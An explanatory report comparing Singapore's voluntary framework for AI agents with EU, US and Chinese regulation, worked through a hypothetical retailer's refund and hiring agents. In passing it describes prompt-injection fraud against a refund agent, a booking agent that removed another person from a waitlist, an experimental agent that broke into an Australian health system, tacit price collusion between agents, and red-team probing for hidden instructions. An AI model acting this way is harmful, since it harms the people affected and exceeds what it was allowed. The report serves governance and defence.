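# Can small states' rules for AI agents shape global practice? Singapore's framework and the large regulatory blocs

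## AI agents, small states and regulatory blocs

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, such as by sending messages, changing records or making payments. In 2026 several governments began to treat agents as a subject for separate rules. Singapore, a city-state of about six million people, published a voluntary framework for agents, which it calls the first by a government. The European Union, the United States and China, each with an economy more than thirty times the size of Singapore's, are taking different approaches. Whether a country as small as Singapore can influence how firms and governments elsewhere handle agents depends partly on markets and partly on what counts as influence.

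### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

When someone types a question to a chatbot, a language model (a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue it) writes a reply, and nothing further happens until a person acts on it. An agent connects the same kind of model to other software. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the country's telecoms and media and promotes its digital industries, describes the parts of an agent in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Singapore framework for short. Instructions in ordinary language set the agent's role and limits, and a memory holds information from earlier steps or sessions. The model plans a series of steps towards the goal, then calls tools, which are its links to other systems, to write to a database, control a device or carry out a transaction.

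IMDA acknowledges that there is no generally agreed definition of an AI agent. China's definition, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), covers intelligent systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". In *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), a working group of government officials at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, emphasises who directs the work. A person sets the goal and the boundaries, and the system plans the steps in between. All three definitions describe something changing in the world without a person making the change, which is the point that matters most to a regulator.

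An online retailer that sells and hires in several countries might run two AI agents. Agent A, in customer service, reads a complaint, looks up the order, issues a refund if the complaint seems justified, and corrects any wrong address or payment detail in the customer's record. Agent B, in recruitment, reads applications, ranks the candidates and emails a rejection to everyone below a cut-off. A chatbot in either job would draft a reply or a shortlist, and an employee would do the rest.

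The first difficulty is permission. Agent A cannot issue refunds unless the retailer gives it access to the payment system, and the retailer has to decide how much access to give. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is the range of things it can do given its tools and its permissions for each one, from its autonomy, which is the degree to which it can decide for itself how to reach the goal. The retailer might let Agent A read orders without changing them, or let it refund sums up to a fixed amount and pass larger ones to an employee. Either limit matters because a language model can misread a request, and because an attacker can hide instructions in the text it reads, which is known as prompt injection. Someone who fools Agent A can get money from it, not just the bad answer a chatbot would give.

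Responsibility for an AI agent's mistake is harder to assign than responsibility for a human clerk's. If an agent refunds the wrong customer, the fault could lie with the company that trained the model, the supplier that built the agent, the manager who set its permissions or the employee who approved the payment. Requiring human approval has limits. An employee who approves several hundred refunds a day will soon approve them by reflex, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) calls automation bias. IMDA also accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale.

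Some agents' mistakes are harder to reverse than others. A wrong address is easy to correct if the retailer's system keeps the old one, but the retailer may not recover a mistaken refund. Agent B's ranking does no harm until the rejection emails go out. After that, a good candidate may take another job, and if the ranking was biased, the retailer has already treated a whole group of people unfairly. Some firms now consider reversibility when deciding which tasks to give an agent. Dayos, an automation company with headquarters in Singapore, scored each type of internal IT request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. It left about 60% of its tickets, such as password resets, to its agent, required an engineer's approval for another 30%, and kept the agent away from the remaining 10%, which included security changes. Using that method, the retailer would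 probably allow small refunds without supervision and have a person approve each candidate's rejection.

### Small states and regulatory blocs

Here, a small state is a country of fewer than about 10 million people, the threshold used by the Forum of Small States, an informal group at the United Nations that Singapore founded in 1992. Population is a crude measure because it ignores economic size. Switzerland, with about nine million people, counts as small but has an economy as large as Poland's, and Singapore's output exceeds that of Malaysia or the Philippines, both far more populous.

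A regulatory bloc is a jurisdiction whose market and enforcement power can change what foreign firms do. The term covers the EU, the United States and China, although only the EU is a bloc in the everyday sense. The table compares them with Singapore. Singapore's population is the June 2026 count from the Singapore government's *Overall Population*, and the EU's is the January 2026 figure that Euronews (2026) reported. The American and Chinese populations are round numbers. The figures for GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year, are the International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2026.

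| | Population | GDP | Share of world GDP | GDP as a multiple of Singapore's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 6.21 million | $0.67 trillion | 0.5% | 1 |
| China | about 1.4 billion | $21.5 trillion | 17% | 32 |
| European Union | 452 million | $22.8 trillion | 18% | 34 |
| United States | about 340 million | $32.6 trillion | 26% | 49 |

A company that left Singapore because its rules were too costly would lose access to half a percent of the world economy, compared with nearly a fifth if it left the EU. This comparison probably understates Singapore's influence over companies, since many banks and technology firms run their Asian operations from there, but no plausible correction would make up the difference.

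A regulatory bloc needs both a large market and the power to penalize firms that ignore its rules. Since August the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had that power over providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can request information, request access to a model for evaluation, require a provider to reduce a risk, seek a model's withdrawal from the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover. Because the fine is based on global turnover, a provider with $10 billion in worldwide sales and $1 billion in the EU would risk up to $300 million, or 30% of its EU sales.

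Some small states belong to regulatory blocs. Estonia and Malta, as EU members, apply the EU's AI law, so a firm that deals with their regulators on AI is dealing with the bloc's rules.

### Guidance, law, standards and tests

Governments can influence AI agents through several instruments, which bind firms to very different degrees. Guidance is published advice that firms can ignore without penalty. Singapore's framework is guidance, and the law firm CMS describes it as a best-practice guide in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. Binding law, such as the EU's AI Act, carries sanctions.

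A technical standard is an agreed specification from a standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It is voluntary until a law or contract requires it. Most US federal work on agents takes this voluntary approach. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, is running a programme on agents. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the programme will produce research on how agents prove their identity and voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards.

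A regulatory sandbox is a testing scheme in which a regulator lets firms try a new product on real customers under limits and supervision. The AI Act provides for national sandboxes for AI, although the EU has given member states until December 2027 to set them up.

These categories overlap. Guidance can become binding in practice if a court or a large customer starts to expect any careful firm to follow it. China's agent policy is hard to classify. Three government bodies issued it jointly as "implementation opinions", a form that steers officials and industry. According to the translation accompanying Geopolitechs' commentary *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the authorities plan filing requirements, testing and product recalls for agents in sensitive sectors, and mandatory standards in fields such as healthcare and transport. They rely mostly on self-assessment and industry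 self-regulation for office work and entertainment. As of 2026, the policy creates few new duties for firms, but it shows where binding rules are likely to appear.

Some rules and guidance are purpose-built, meaning they were written specifically for AI agents. Other laws or regimes apply to agents by extension, because legislators wrote them for AI in general or for something else. The Singapore framework is purpose-built, although IMDA based it on a general AI framework from 2020. The EU regulates agents by extension. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions agents as one of the many kinds of tool in which companies use general-purpose models, and attaches the duties to the models.

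The retailer's two agents show the effect of extending existing rules to agents. The AI Act classes AI for employment decisions as high-risk, so Agent B will face heavy obligations, which the National Law Review, an American legal publication, reports will apply from December 2027. The same obligations would apply if Agent B were a plain ranking program that had no tools and could not send email. The publication's examples of high-risk uses also include education, credit assessment and law enforcement, but not refunds. Agent A therefore looks likely to face only lighter duties, such as telling customers that they are dealing with a machine, even though it is the one moving money. The Act classifies the two agents by the subject they deal with, whereas a regulator starting from agents would first consider what each can do and whether anyone can undo it.

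Extending existing rules to AI agents is not necessarily worse than writing new ones. Regulators can impose penalties straight away, and they don't have to write detailed rules for a technology that may look different in a year. Rules written for agents fit them better but become outdated faster. Singapore's IMDA, for example, revised its framework within four months, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

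A country's size does not determine whether it writes new rules for AI agents or extends existing ones. China is a large bloc and has written a policy specifically for agents, and the American standards programme also focuses on them. Estonia and Malta are small and extend existing rules to agents through the EU. This matters for any claim about Singapore's influence, because a third country could adopt a rule on agents in 2028 that resembles Singapore's but came from Beijing or NIST.

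### The sequence in 2026

Singapore's head start was short. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* appeared 26 days after the Singapore framework, and the Chinese policy about fifteen weeks after it. The EU's dates concern the AI Act, and the Council of the EU's *Timeline* records when ministers approved the change to the Act's deadlines.

| Date in 2026 | Jurisdiction | Event |
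|---|---|---|
| 22 January | Singapore | IMDA's framework for agents appears |
| 17 February | United States | NIST announces its AI Agent Standards Initiative |
| 8 May | China | Three government bodies issue the agent policy |
| 20 May | Singapore | IMDA publishes a revised framework |
| 29 June | European Union | The Council approves the amended AI Act timetable |
| 2 August | European Union | The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin |

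### What "shaping global practice" could mean

Singapore's government has been open about wanting influence. One aim of its national AI strategy, quoted in Yang's *Transnational AI Ethics and Singapore's Position in International Ethical Fragmentation*, is to establish the country as "an ambitious and pragmatic international partner on AI innovation and governance". The blocs want influence too. The Council of the EU said in 2024 that the AI Act could set a global standard, NIST wants American leadership in the international standards bodies, and the Chinese authorities intend to take an active part in writing international standards for agents.

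Singapore could influence other governments to adopt its rules. A regulator in another country might decide that some AI agents need a person's approval before doing anything irreversible, and take the wording from Singapore's IMDA. This kind of influence is the easiest to document, since governments publish their rules and often name the ones they drew on. It is also easy to overestimate, because a minister can cite the Singapore framework in a speech without anything changing for firms in the country.

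Firms could also follow the rules abroad. The retailer might set a refund limit for Agent A to satisfy its Singapore office and keep the same limit in Berlin and Chicago, where no law requires it, because running one system is cheaper than running three. Outsiders rarely see such decisions. Even where they do, the firm's practice may have influenced the framework instead, because IMDA drew on leading companies' existing practices when it wrote the framework, and the revised version includes case studies from Google, Tencent and Workday.

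The framework's content could also pass into technical standards. If an international standard for agents adopted an idea from Singapore, such as separate limits on each tool, and a large buyer required certification in its contracts, the retailer would end up following that idea even if nobody there had heard of the framework. A small market is less of a handicap here, because influence depends on having a usable draft and sending people to the committee that writes the text. Standards bodies can take years to finish a standard, though, and American and Chinese delegations will also be on the committee.

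## Singapore's framework for AI agents

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, launched the framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to MDDI's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), IMDA wrote it for organisations that want to deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The framework treats companies that train the underlying models mainly as suppliers. The current text is version 1.5, which IMDA published in May 2026 and updated on 5 June. Its four parts cover limiting an agent's powers in advance, making people accountable for it, controlling and testing it, and preparing its users.

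### Limiting an agent's powers

IMDA begins with the choice of task. Some jobs suit an ordinary rule-based program better than an agent, and a firm should weigh the risk of each use against the benefit. Risk depends on how bad a mistake would be and how likely it is. A mistake is worse if the agent handles money or personal data, can change records as well as read them, or takes actions that are hard to undo. Mistakes become more likely as the agent gets more freedom, a harder task or more exposure to outside material, such as web pages an attacker might have written.

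The firm should then give each agent only the tools and data that its task requires, a rule known in computer security as least privilege. IMDA prefers limits that software enforces to limits written into the agent's instructions. For example, an agent without credentials for the payroll database cannot open it, even if the agent misreads its instructions or a prompt injection overrides them.

Every agent should also have its own identity, so that logs record which agent did what, and for whom. IMDA recommends linking each identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and keeping all the identities in one central list. Permissions should expire and never exceed those of the person the agent is acting for, so an assistant working for a junior accountant could not open files that the accountant cannot open. IMDA concedes that most login systems, which assume one person per account,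 do not work well with an agent that serves several people or creates other agents to share the work.

Some risk will remain after all this. The firm decides for itself whether to accept it, and needs no outside approval.

### Keeping people accountable

IMDA divides responsibility within a firm among four groups. Senior managers decide which uses to permit. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents. Security teams set basic protections and test them by trying to break in. Employees who work with agents follow the rules and report faults.

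A person should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions and behaviour that seems unusual for the agent, such as opening a database unrelated to its job. Approval requests should be short and state the risk. For the riskiest actions, the firm can require the approver to write down a reason before deciding. If the approver is unreachable, the request is denied.

To detect automation bias, IMDA suggests tracking how often human approvers reject or change what the agent proposes, and how long they take. Very few rejections or very quick decisions may mean that approvers have stopped reading the requests, or that the agent is good at its job. A firm could tell the difference by including a few test requests that any attentive person would refuse.

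IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include making payments and sending communications. Read literally, this would require a customer service agent to get approval before answering an email. IMDA can't intend that, because elsewhere it describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. Each firm therefore has to decide for itself which actions need approval. This works well enough for advice, but a regulator that wanted to fine firms would first have to specify which actions those are.

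### Technical controls and users

The technical part covers an agent from design to daily use. During design, the firm might restrict the agent to a list of trusted outside servers, or leave less room for stray instructions by making agents exchange information in a fixed format instead of free text. In the testing that follows, IMDA wants firms to run the same test many times, because an agent can respond differently to identical inputs.

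A cautious launch limits the damage from problems that testing missed. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services, gave AI coding agents only to its own developers at first. It kept the agents off critical systems and blocked them from outside tool servers. It is now extending access to developers in other agencies and will later include contractors.

Once an agent is running, the firm should log its actions in records that nobody can delete and set alerts for warning signs, such as repeated attempts to open a forbidden file. It should also review the system after any significant change, including a new version of the underlying model, even one the supplier describes as an improvement.

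The last part concerns users. Firms should tell outside users, such as customers, at the start that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do, and whom to contact if it goes wrong. Employees who use agents in their own work also need training, including practice doing that work themselves. IMDA worries that if agents take over entry-level tasks, a firm may eventually have no one who can do them unaided.

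### What the May revision added

In May IMDA added a discussion of what can happen when agents interact. In one of its examples, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while an agent that protects revenue blocks refunds above a threshold. Agents can also interpret a shared task differently and work towards different goals. Pricing agents at rival firms might watch one another's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to collude.

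Testing each agent alone will miss these problems. A firm can test its own agents together, but it can't test a competitor's. IMDA recognises this difficulty, but advising firms one at a time can do little to solve it.

The revision also treats third-party suppliers as a risk factor, since a firm may see little of how a bought agent works or what it does with data. IMDA advises firms to ask the supplier for logs of the agent's tool use and a separate identity for each agent, and to look for another supplier or keep the agent away from sensitive data if these aren't available. The drug company MSD confines agents that come with bought software to that software by default, because vendors test their agents inside their own products and may not have tested how they behave in other vendors' products.

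Most of the new material is case studies. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. The agent calculates salaries and contributions, checks expense claims and pays the staff. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies the employee records the agent can use, the contribution rates, the expense limits, and a cap on the total bank transfer, set at base salaries plus a margin.

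The agent works with reference codes and never sees a salary or a bank account number. That data stays in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer's hardware. Every action the agent attempts passes through the same area, which checks it against the credential, blocks anything out of scope and records the attempt in a log that nobody can alter. An attacker who fools the agent therefore can't obtain the personal data from it or raise the total above the ceiling. The ceiling would not prevent every mistake, such as overpaying an expense claim within the limits.

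IMDA's account gives no error rates, and Terminal 3 sells privacy infrastructure of this kind. In another case study, Dayos sorts IT requests by risk, and it too sells the platform it describes. These examples are good evidence that a firm can put IMDA's advice into practice, but weaker evidence of how well the controls work.

### Agent A under the framework

The retailer could apply the same process to Agent A, its customer service agent. IMDA sets no figures, so the amounts below are illustrative.

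| Task | Agent A's permission | Human approval | What the log records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Read-only, for the customer who is complaining | None | Customer, record opened, time |
| Refund up to $50 | Original payment method only, one refund per order | None, but an employee checks a weekly sample | Amount, reason, evidence used |
| Refund from $50 to $500 | Propose only | An employee approves or refuses | Proposal, employee's name, decision, time taken |
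| Refund above $500 | None: Agent A passes the case on | A manager decides and writes a reason | Handover and reason |
| Correct an address | Change the address field; the system keeps the old one | Only if a parcel is already on its way | Old and new address, who asked |
| Change payment details | None: the customer enters them on a secure page | Not applicable | Any attempt by Agent A, which also triggers an alert |

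The last row removes a power Agent A had before. IMDA advises letting users take over when they have to type in sensitive data, which prevents the agent from leaking card numbers because it never has access to them.

The $50 threshold makes the approver's job manageable. If 400 refund requests arrive in a day and 320 are for $50 or less, the employee reviews only the other 80. But the retailer can still lose money through small refunds, because someone who found a message that reliably produced a $49 refund could keep sending it from new accounts. The retailer would therefore also cap the total that Agent A can pay out in a day. Most of this is ordinary fraud control that shops already apply to human staff.

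Before launch, the retailer would test awkward cases, such as a complaint with hidden instructions, a customer who asks about someone else's order, and a $51 refund when no approver is available. It might launch in one country first. It would notify customers that they were dealing with an AI agent and give them a way to reach a person. Staff would still process some refunds by hand so they could take over if Agent A failed.

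### Testing agents and accrediting testers

At the January launch, MDDI said that IMDA was working on guidelines for testing agents. IMDA published them on 14 October 2026 as the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) describes the kit's four steps, in which a firm identifies the risks, designs tests, analyses the results and logs, and keeps monitoring and retesting. The kit extends IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines for chatbots and other programs built on large language models (LLMs).

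The main difference from chatbot testing is that the tester examines everything the agent did to reach its result. According to Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, that includes the tools it used, the information it opened, the decisions it made, and whether it stayed within its permissions. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent in Australia asked to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the user got a place might have passed the agent.

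In an earlier experiment, Google and three Singapore government agencies tested agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. According to IMDA, one agent helped people apply for social assistance, and in a significant number of cases it entered personal details that did not belong in the application. The logs of its reasoning showed that it sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to use everything it had received. The testers could then write more specific instructions. IMDA cautions that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did, so the record of its actions is safer evidence.

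The kit draws on the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in which specialist testing firms examine other companies' AI systems. One of them, Knovel Engineering, tested an internal agent at City Developments Limited (CDL), a Singapore property company. CDL mainly worried that the agent might reveal information to employees not authorised to see it. Knovel used seven user accounts with different access rights across four areas of the business. It asked questions that moved gradually towards forbidden subjects and compared the answers with those that authorised users received. It also gave the agent partly correct guesses about its hidden instructions to see whether it would correct them. IMDA's summary describes the method but does not report how often the agent leaked information.

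CDL's sandbox test was an outside check on an internal system, not a trial on real customers as in a regulatory sandbox. It resembles the 2025 Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 16 testing firms with 17 companies from ten industries, according to TechNode Global. For the October kit, IMDA also consulted the Singapore AI Safety Institute and more than 20 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel.

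On the day the kit came out, Ng announced the first five firms accredited as AI testers: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The AI Verify Foundation, an IMDA subsidiary that develops AI testing tools and standards, runs the scheme and evaluates each applicant's technical competence, track record and finances. Accreditation lasts a year and covers only particular kinds of testing, so a firm that can test a chatbot for bias may not be approved to test a payment agent.

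Four of the five firms also appear among the organisations that IMDA thanks for contributing to the framework. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small market with few specialists, and it means the testers know the framework well. But these firms now earn money from checking whether others follow advice they helped to write.

### Legal status and the debate on binding rules

The testing kits, like the framework, are voluntary, but general laws still apply to a firm's agents. In a reply to a parliamentary question on 14 October 2025, MDDI said that existing rules already cover agents, and named the Personal Data Protection Act and the Workplace Fairness Act among others. If Agent A sent one customer's address to another customer, the retailer would face the same data protection law as if a clerk had sent it.

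It is less clear how far a firm is liable for harm that no specific law covers. IMDA holds deployers accountable for what their agents do, but this is a principle of good management and doesn't determine who pays compensation. Cai Yinzhou, a member of parliament, asked what standard of care applies to firms whose agents act without human review. In its reply of 5 August 2026, MDDI referred to the framework's advice on oversight and named no legal standard.

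Several MPs have asked what would make the government go beyond voluntary guidance. Sylvia Lim, an opposition MP, asked what would trigger enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. MDDI named no trigger in its reply of 6 May 2026. The ministry said it would watch how each sector uses agents, learn from other countries and adjust the framework as necessary.

Alex Yeo asked a similar question two months later and got a fuller answer. According to MDDI's reply of 7 July 2026, the need for regulation depends on how people use the technology, what harm it may cause, and whether existing measures deal with that harm. If they do not, and the government can design a suitable response, it will act. The ministry's example was a law against digitally manipulated content of election candidates. These considerations are sensible, but they set no thresholds that a firm could use to predict when a rule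 was coming. MDDI has since referred other MPs to the same answer.

Singapore's government came under more pressure in September, when Australia's prime minister revealed that an experimental OpenAI agent had broken into a government health system in June. According to AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026), OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian authorities only weeks later. At least three Singapore MPs submitted parliamentary questions. Teo replied on 6 October that no Singapore agency had received a report of a cyberattack by an unsupervised agent, and that the government was still studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses.

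The next day Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in the ministry, told parliament that the risks of agents were "extensions of existing challenges" and that the government was reviewing how to adapt its rules. MDDI had given that answer in almost the same words a year earlier. Alex Yam asked whether AI developers had to notify the authorities promptly of an incident. Tan said that Singapore welcomed companies taking responsibility and that the government would keep reviewing its reporting rules, but he did not cite any such duty.

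The Australian case also shows a limit that would remain even if the framework were compulsory. IMDA's advice is for organisations that deploy agents, but OpenAI's agent was experimental and harmed a government that had not deployed it. Singapore has turned to diplomacy to address this problem. In September, it joined the EU and 19 other countries in calling for stronger safeguards for the most advanced models (Chee, 2026, *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach*).

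The latest statement was about identifying agents. In a debate on 4 November, Tin Pei Ling, an MP, proposed a national registry where anyone could check who is behind an agent and what it is allowed to do. AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) reports that Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state, supported the aim but left open whether Singapore would eventually need a registry. GovTech is already building an internal one that records the agents each public agency uses and the officer responsible for them. IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and others whether the domain name system, which matches internet names to addresses, could also identify agents.

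### Why banking and health may come first

If Singapore adopts binding rules, it would most likely start with banking and healthcare. In the July reply, MDDI said that sector guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give regulators useful feedback as they consider future policies. It named the Ministry of Health's updated guidelines on AI in healthcare and guidelines on managing AI risk, on which the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, has held a consultation.

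Sector regulators also have more power over the firms they license than IMDA has over a retailer. Hospitals and clinics need licences from the Ministry of Health. Banks need a licence from MAS, which considers how well they follow its guidelines when it assesses their risk, so they have reason to take a guideline seriously before it becomes a rule.

Finance is also furthest along in the technical work. AsiaOne reports that MAS is developing a system called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime with banks and AI firms. It would verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction and keep records that auditors can check. If MAS later required banks to use it, IMDA's advice on identity, permissions and logs would become compulsory for a bank's payment agent but stay optional for Agent A.

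### Whether voluntary guidance changes much

In May, Lim asked, partly as an objection, how the ministry could ensure "meaningful human accountability" for agents that deal with the public when nothing requires firms to disclose that they are using one. Customers who don't know that an agent refused their refund are unlikely to ask who is responsible. The lack of penalties makes the problem worse, because careful firms pay for approvals and logs that careless firms can skip.

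MDDI replied that the framework already advises firms to tell users they are dealing with an agent, and that uses and safeguards are still evolving. Teo has argued more directly for patience. Fintech News Singapore quotes the minister as saying that the risks of agents that decide for people are "honestly not completely well understood". A detailed law passed in January would have omitted several of the risks that IMDA added in May.

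That is a good reason not to write approval thresholds into law yet, but a weaker reason to leave disclosure voluntary. Duties to tell customers that they are talking to an agent and to report serious incidents would not go out of date when the technology changed.

Evidence on whether firms in Singapore follow the advice is mostly indirect. When Cai asked how MDDI would audit AI models for compliance with its AI governance framework, the ministry's reply of 25 February 2026 mentioned guidelines and testing tools but no audit. The May revision contains fourteen case studies from firms and public agencies, which show controls applied to real systems. However, these organisations volunteered, and at least one set of controls is older than the framework. GovTech began its staged launch of coding agents in October 2025, three months before IMDA published anything on the subject.

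There is also some sign of caution in the wider market. At an industry meeting described in AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Agentic AI Systems in the Real World*, a speaker from IBM said that most of the company's clients in the region were limiting their agents' autonomy for now. The clients may have been following official advice, or may not have trusted the agents yet.

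## How the EU, the United States and China govern agents

Singapore has published non-binding guidance on agents and left any law for later. The EU is applying its existing AI Act of 2024 to agents without changing it. The United States is helping industry write technical standards, and China has published a plan that both promotes and restrains agents. Unlike the United States and China, the EU has a general AI law backed by fines, but much of that law does not apply to agents like the retailer's Agent A.

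### How the AI Act reaches agents

The Act does not define AI agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, agents are not a separate category, because the Act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose model "are sufficient to cover AI agents". An AI system is, roughly, software that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce content, decisions or other outputs that can affect its surroundings. Agent A easily fits this definition. The language model inside it is a general-purpose model, so the company that trained the model also has duties under the Act.

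The Commission says only that an agent "typically" meets both definitions, since people use the word "agent" for several kinds of software, and it calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". But any rule for AI systems or general-purpose models applies to an agent that meets the relevant definition, and four groups of rules matter most.

**Banned practices.** The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists nine practices that the Act prohibits. The most relevant to agents are harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, such as old age. Suppose the retailer told Agent A to keep refunds low, and the agent began frightening elderly customers with invented legal costs until they dropped their complaints. The ban applies only where significant harm is reasonably likely, so talking someone out of a $40 refund would probably not break it, but frightening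 a confused customer into paying thousands might. The Commission notes that companies may have to build safeguards into an agent at the design stage to comply.

**Disclosure.** Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, to design those systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, named AI agents alongside chatbots when the Commission issued its guidelines on the article, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Providers must also put machine-readable marks on generated content, a duty that began on 2 December for systems already on the market in August. A firm that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million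 or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Singapore only recommends that people be told they are dealing with an AI.

**Duties on model makers.** A company that provides a general-purpose model has to document it, pass information to the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or a loss of human control. Whether the European Commission puts a model in this class can depend on its autonomy and use of tools. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, whose safety chapter covers the agentic use of models.

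The EU AI Act places its heaviest obligations on high-risk AI, which is used for sensitive purposes including hiring, credit, education and some public services. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of the training data, and design the system to log events automatically and to let a person understand, override or stop it. The Act also mentions automation bias, which concerns IMDA too. A firm that uses such a system must assign competent people to oversee it and tell people when it is used to make decisions about them.

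### The delay to the high-risk rules

On 16 June 2026 the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone the high-risk duties, and the Council agreed at the end of the month. Duties for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to start in August 2026 and now begin on 2 December 2027. Duties for AI inside regulated products, such as a surgical robot's safety component, begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

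The amendment could have added rules on agents to the law, but there is little sign that it did. The European Parliament's announcement of the vote, *AI Act* (2026), leads with the delay, a ban on apps that create fake nude images, and the removal of overlapping rules for machinery.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the delay gives the EU more time without solving anything, and that the changes are more cosmetic than real. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, whereas someone worried about agents might object that it demands too little of other systems. The law could change again before Agent B has to comply with it.

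### Who enforces the Act

Since 2 August the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to use the enforcement powers over model makers described earlier. It also enforces the bans and disclosure rules when one company made both the system and its underlying model, or when the system is inside one of the very largest online platforms or search engines. National authorities normally enforce them in other cases. The AI Office would therefore be responsible for Agent A if the retailer bought it from the company that made its model, but a national authority would normally be responsible if a software supplier had built it on another company's model.

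The AI Office has opened channels for individuals to complain, for staff to report violations confidentially, and for firms that build on a general-purpose model to report the model's provider. It also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. National enforcement is less certain. The European Commission says effective enforcement will depend on member states designating their authorities properly and giving them enough resources, which suggests it is not confident that all member states have done so.

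### Agents A and B under the Act

The table applies these rules to the retailer's two agents, assuming that the retailer built both of them on another company's model.

| Rule | Agent A (refunds) | Agent B (hiring) | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | Applies, but matters only if customers risk significant harm | Applies, but is unlikely to matter | February 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | Yes | Yes, if it corresponds with applicants | August 2026 |
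| Duties on the model's maker | None for the retailer | None for the retailer | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| High-risk duties | No | Yes | December 2027 |

The Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace, and the ban probably extends to recruitment. So the retailer would probably break the law if it added a tool to Agent B that inferred applicants' emotions from recorded interviews.

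Other EU law already applies to Agent B, so the retailer can't treat it as unregulated before December 2027. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect people. The regulation's preamble gives recruitment without human involvement as an example. A retailer whose agent rejected candidates without human review would already risk breaking this rule, unless an exception such as explicit consent applied.

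By contrast, once the retailer using Agent A has told customers that they are talking to an AI, the Act does little to regulate how much money the agent can pay out, whether anyone approves the payments or what happens if an attacker takes control of it.

| Change | Under the AI Act | Under the Singapore framework |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A's refund limit rises from $50 to $5,000 | No change | Risk rises, and a person should approve large refunds |
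| Agent A starts deciding who may pay by instalments | Probably becomes high-risk, as a form of credit assessment | Depends on its data and on how easily staff can reverse a decision |
| Agent B loses its email tool and can only draft a shortlist | Still high-risk | Risk falls, because nothing happens until an employee acts |
| Agent B ranks product photos instead of applicants | No longer high-risk | Risk falls, mostly because a mistake does less harm |

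The EU AI Act sorts agents by what a firm uses them for, and the Singapore framework mainly by what they can do. IMDA also considers how serious a mistake would be, which depends on the use, and under the Act, the Commission considers autonomy and tools when it decides which models pose systemic risk. But that assessment covers the model in general, so it doesn't change when a retailer gives one agent access to its payment system.

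Sorting agents by use can miss a dangerous agent with a routine job, such as a bookkeeping agent that holds the password to every bank account. Sorting by powers can miss a program that only produces a score, which matters if employers follow the score without question.

### The United States: standards before rules

Congress has passed no general AI law. The main federal work on agents is the AI Agent Standards Initiative, run by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's case for the initiative is largely commercial. It argues that people will not widely adopt agents that are unreliable or can't work with one another and with outside systems, and that the market could fragment. It wants the initiative to build confidence while "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

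The work has three strands. The first helps industry write standards. NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and publishes voluntary guidelines. This strand also aims to keep the United States a leader in the international standards bodies. The second supports open protocols, the shared formats that let an agent use a tool or communicate with another agent. The National Science Foundation, a federal research funder, pays for security work on open-source projects in this area. The third is research into how agents prove their identity and how well they resist attack, including evaluations that would let buyers compare products.

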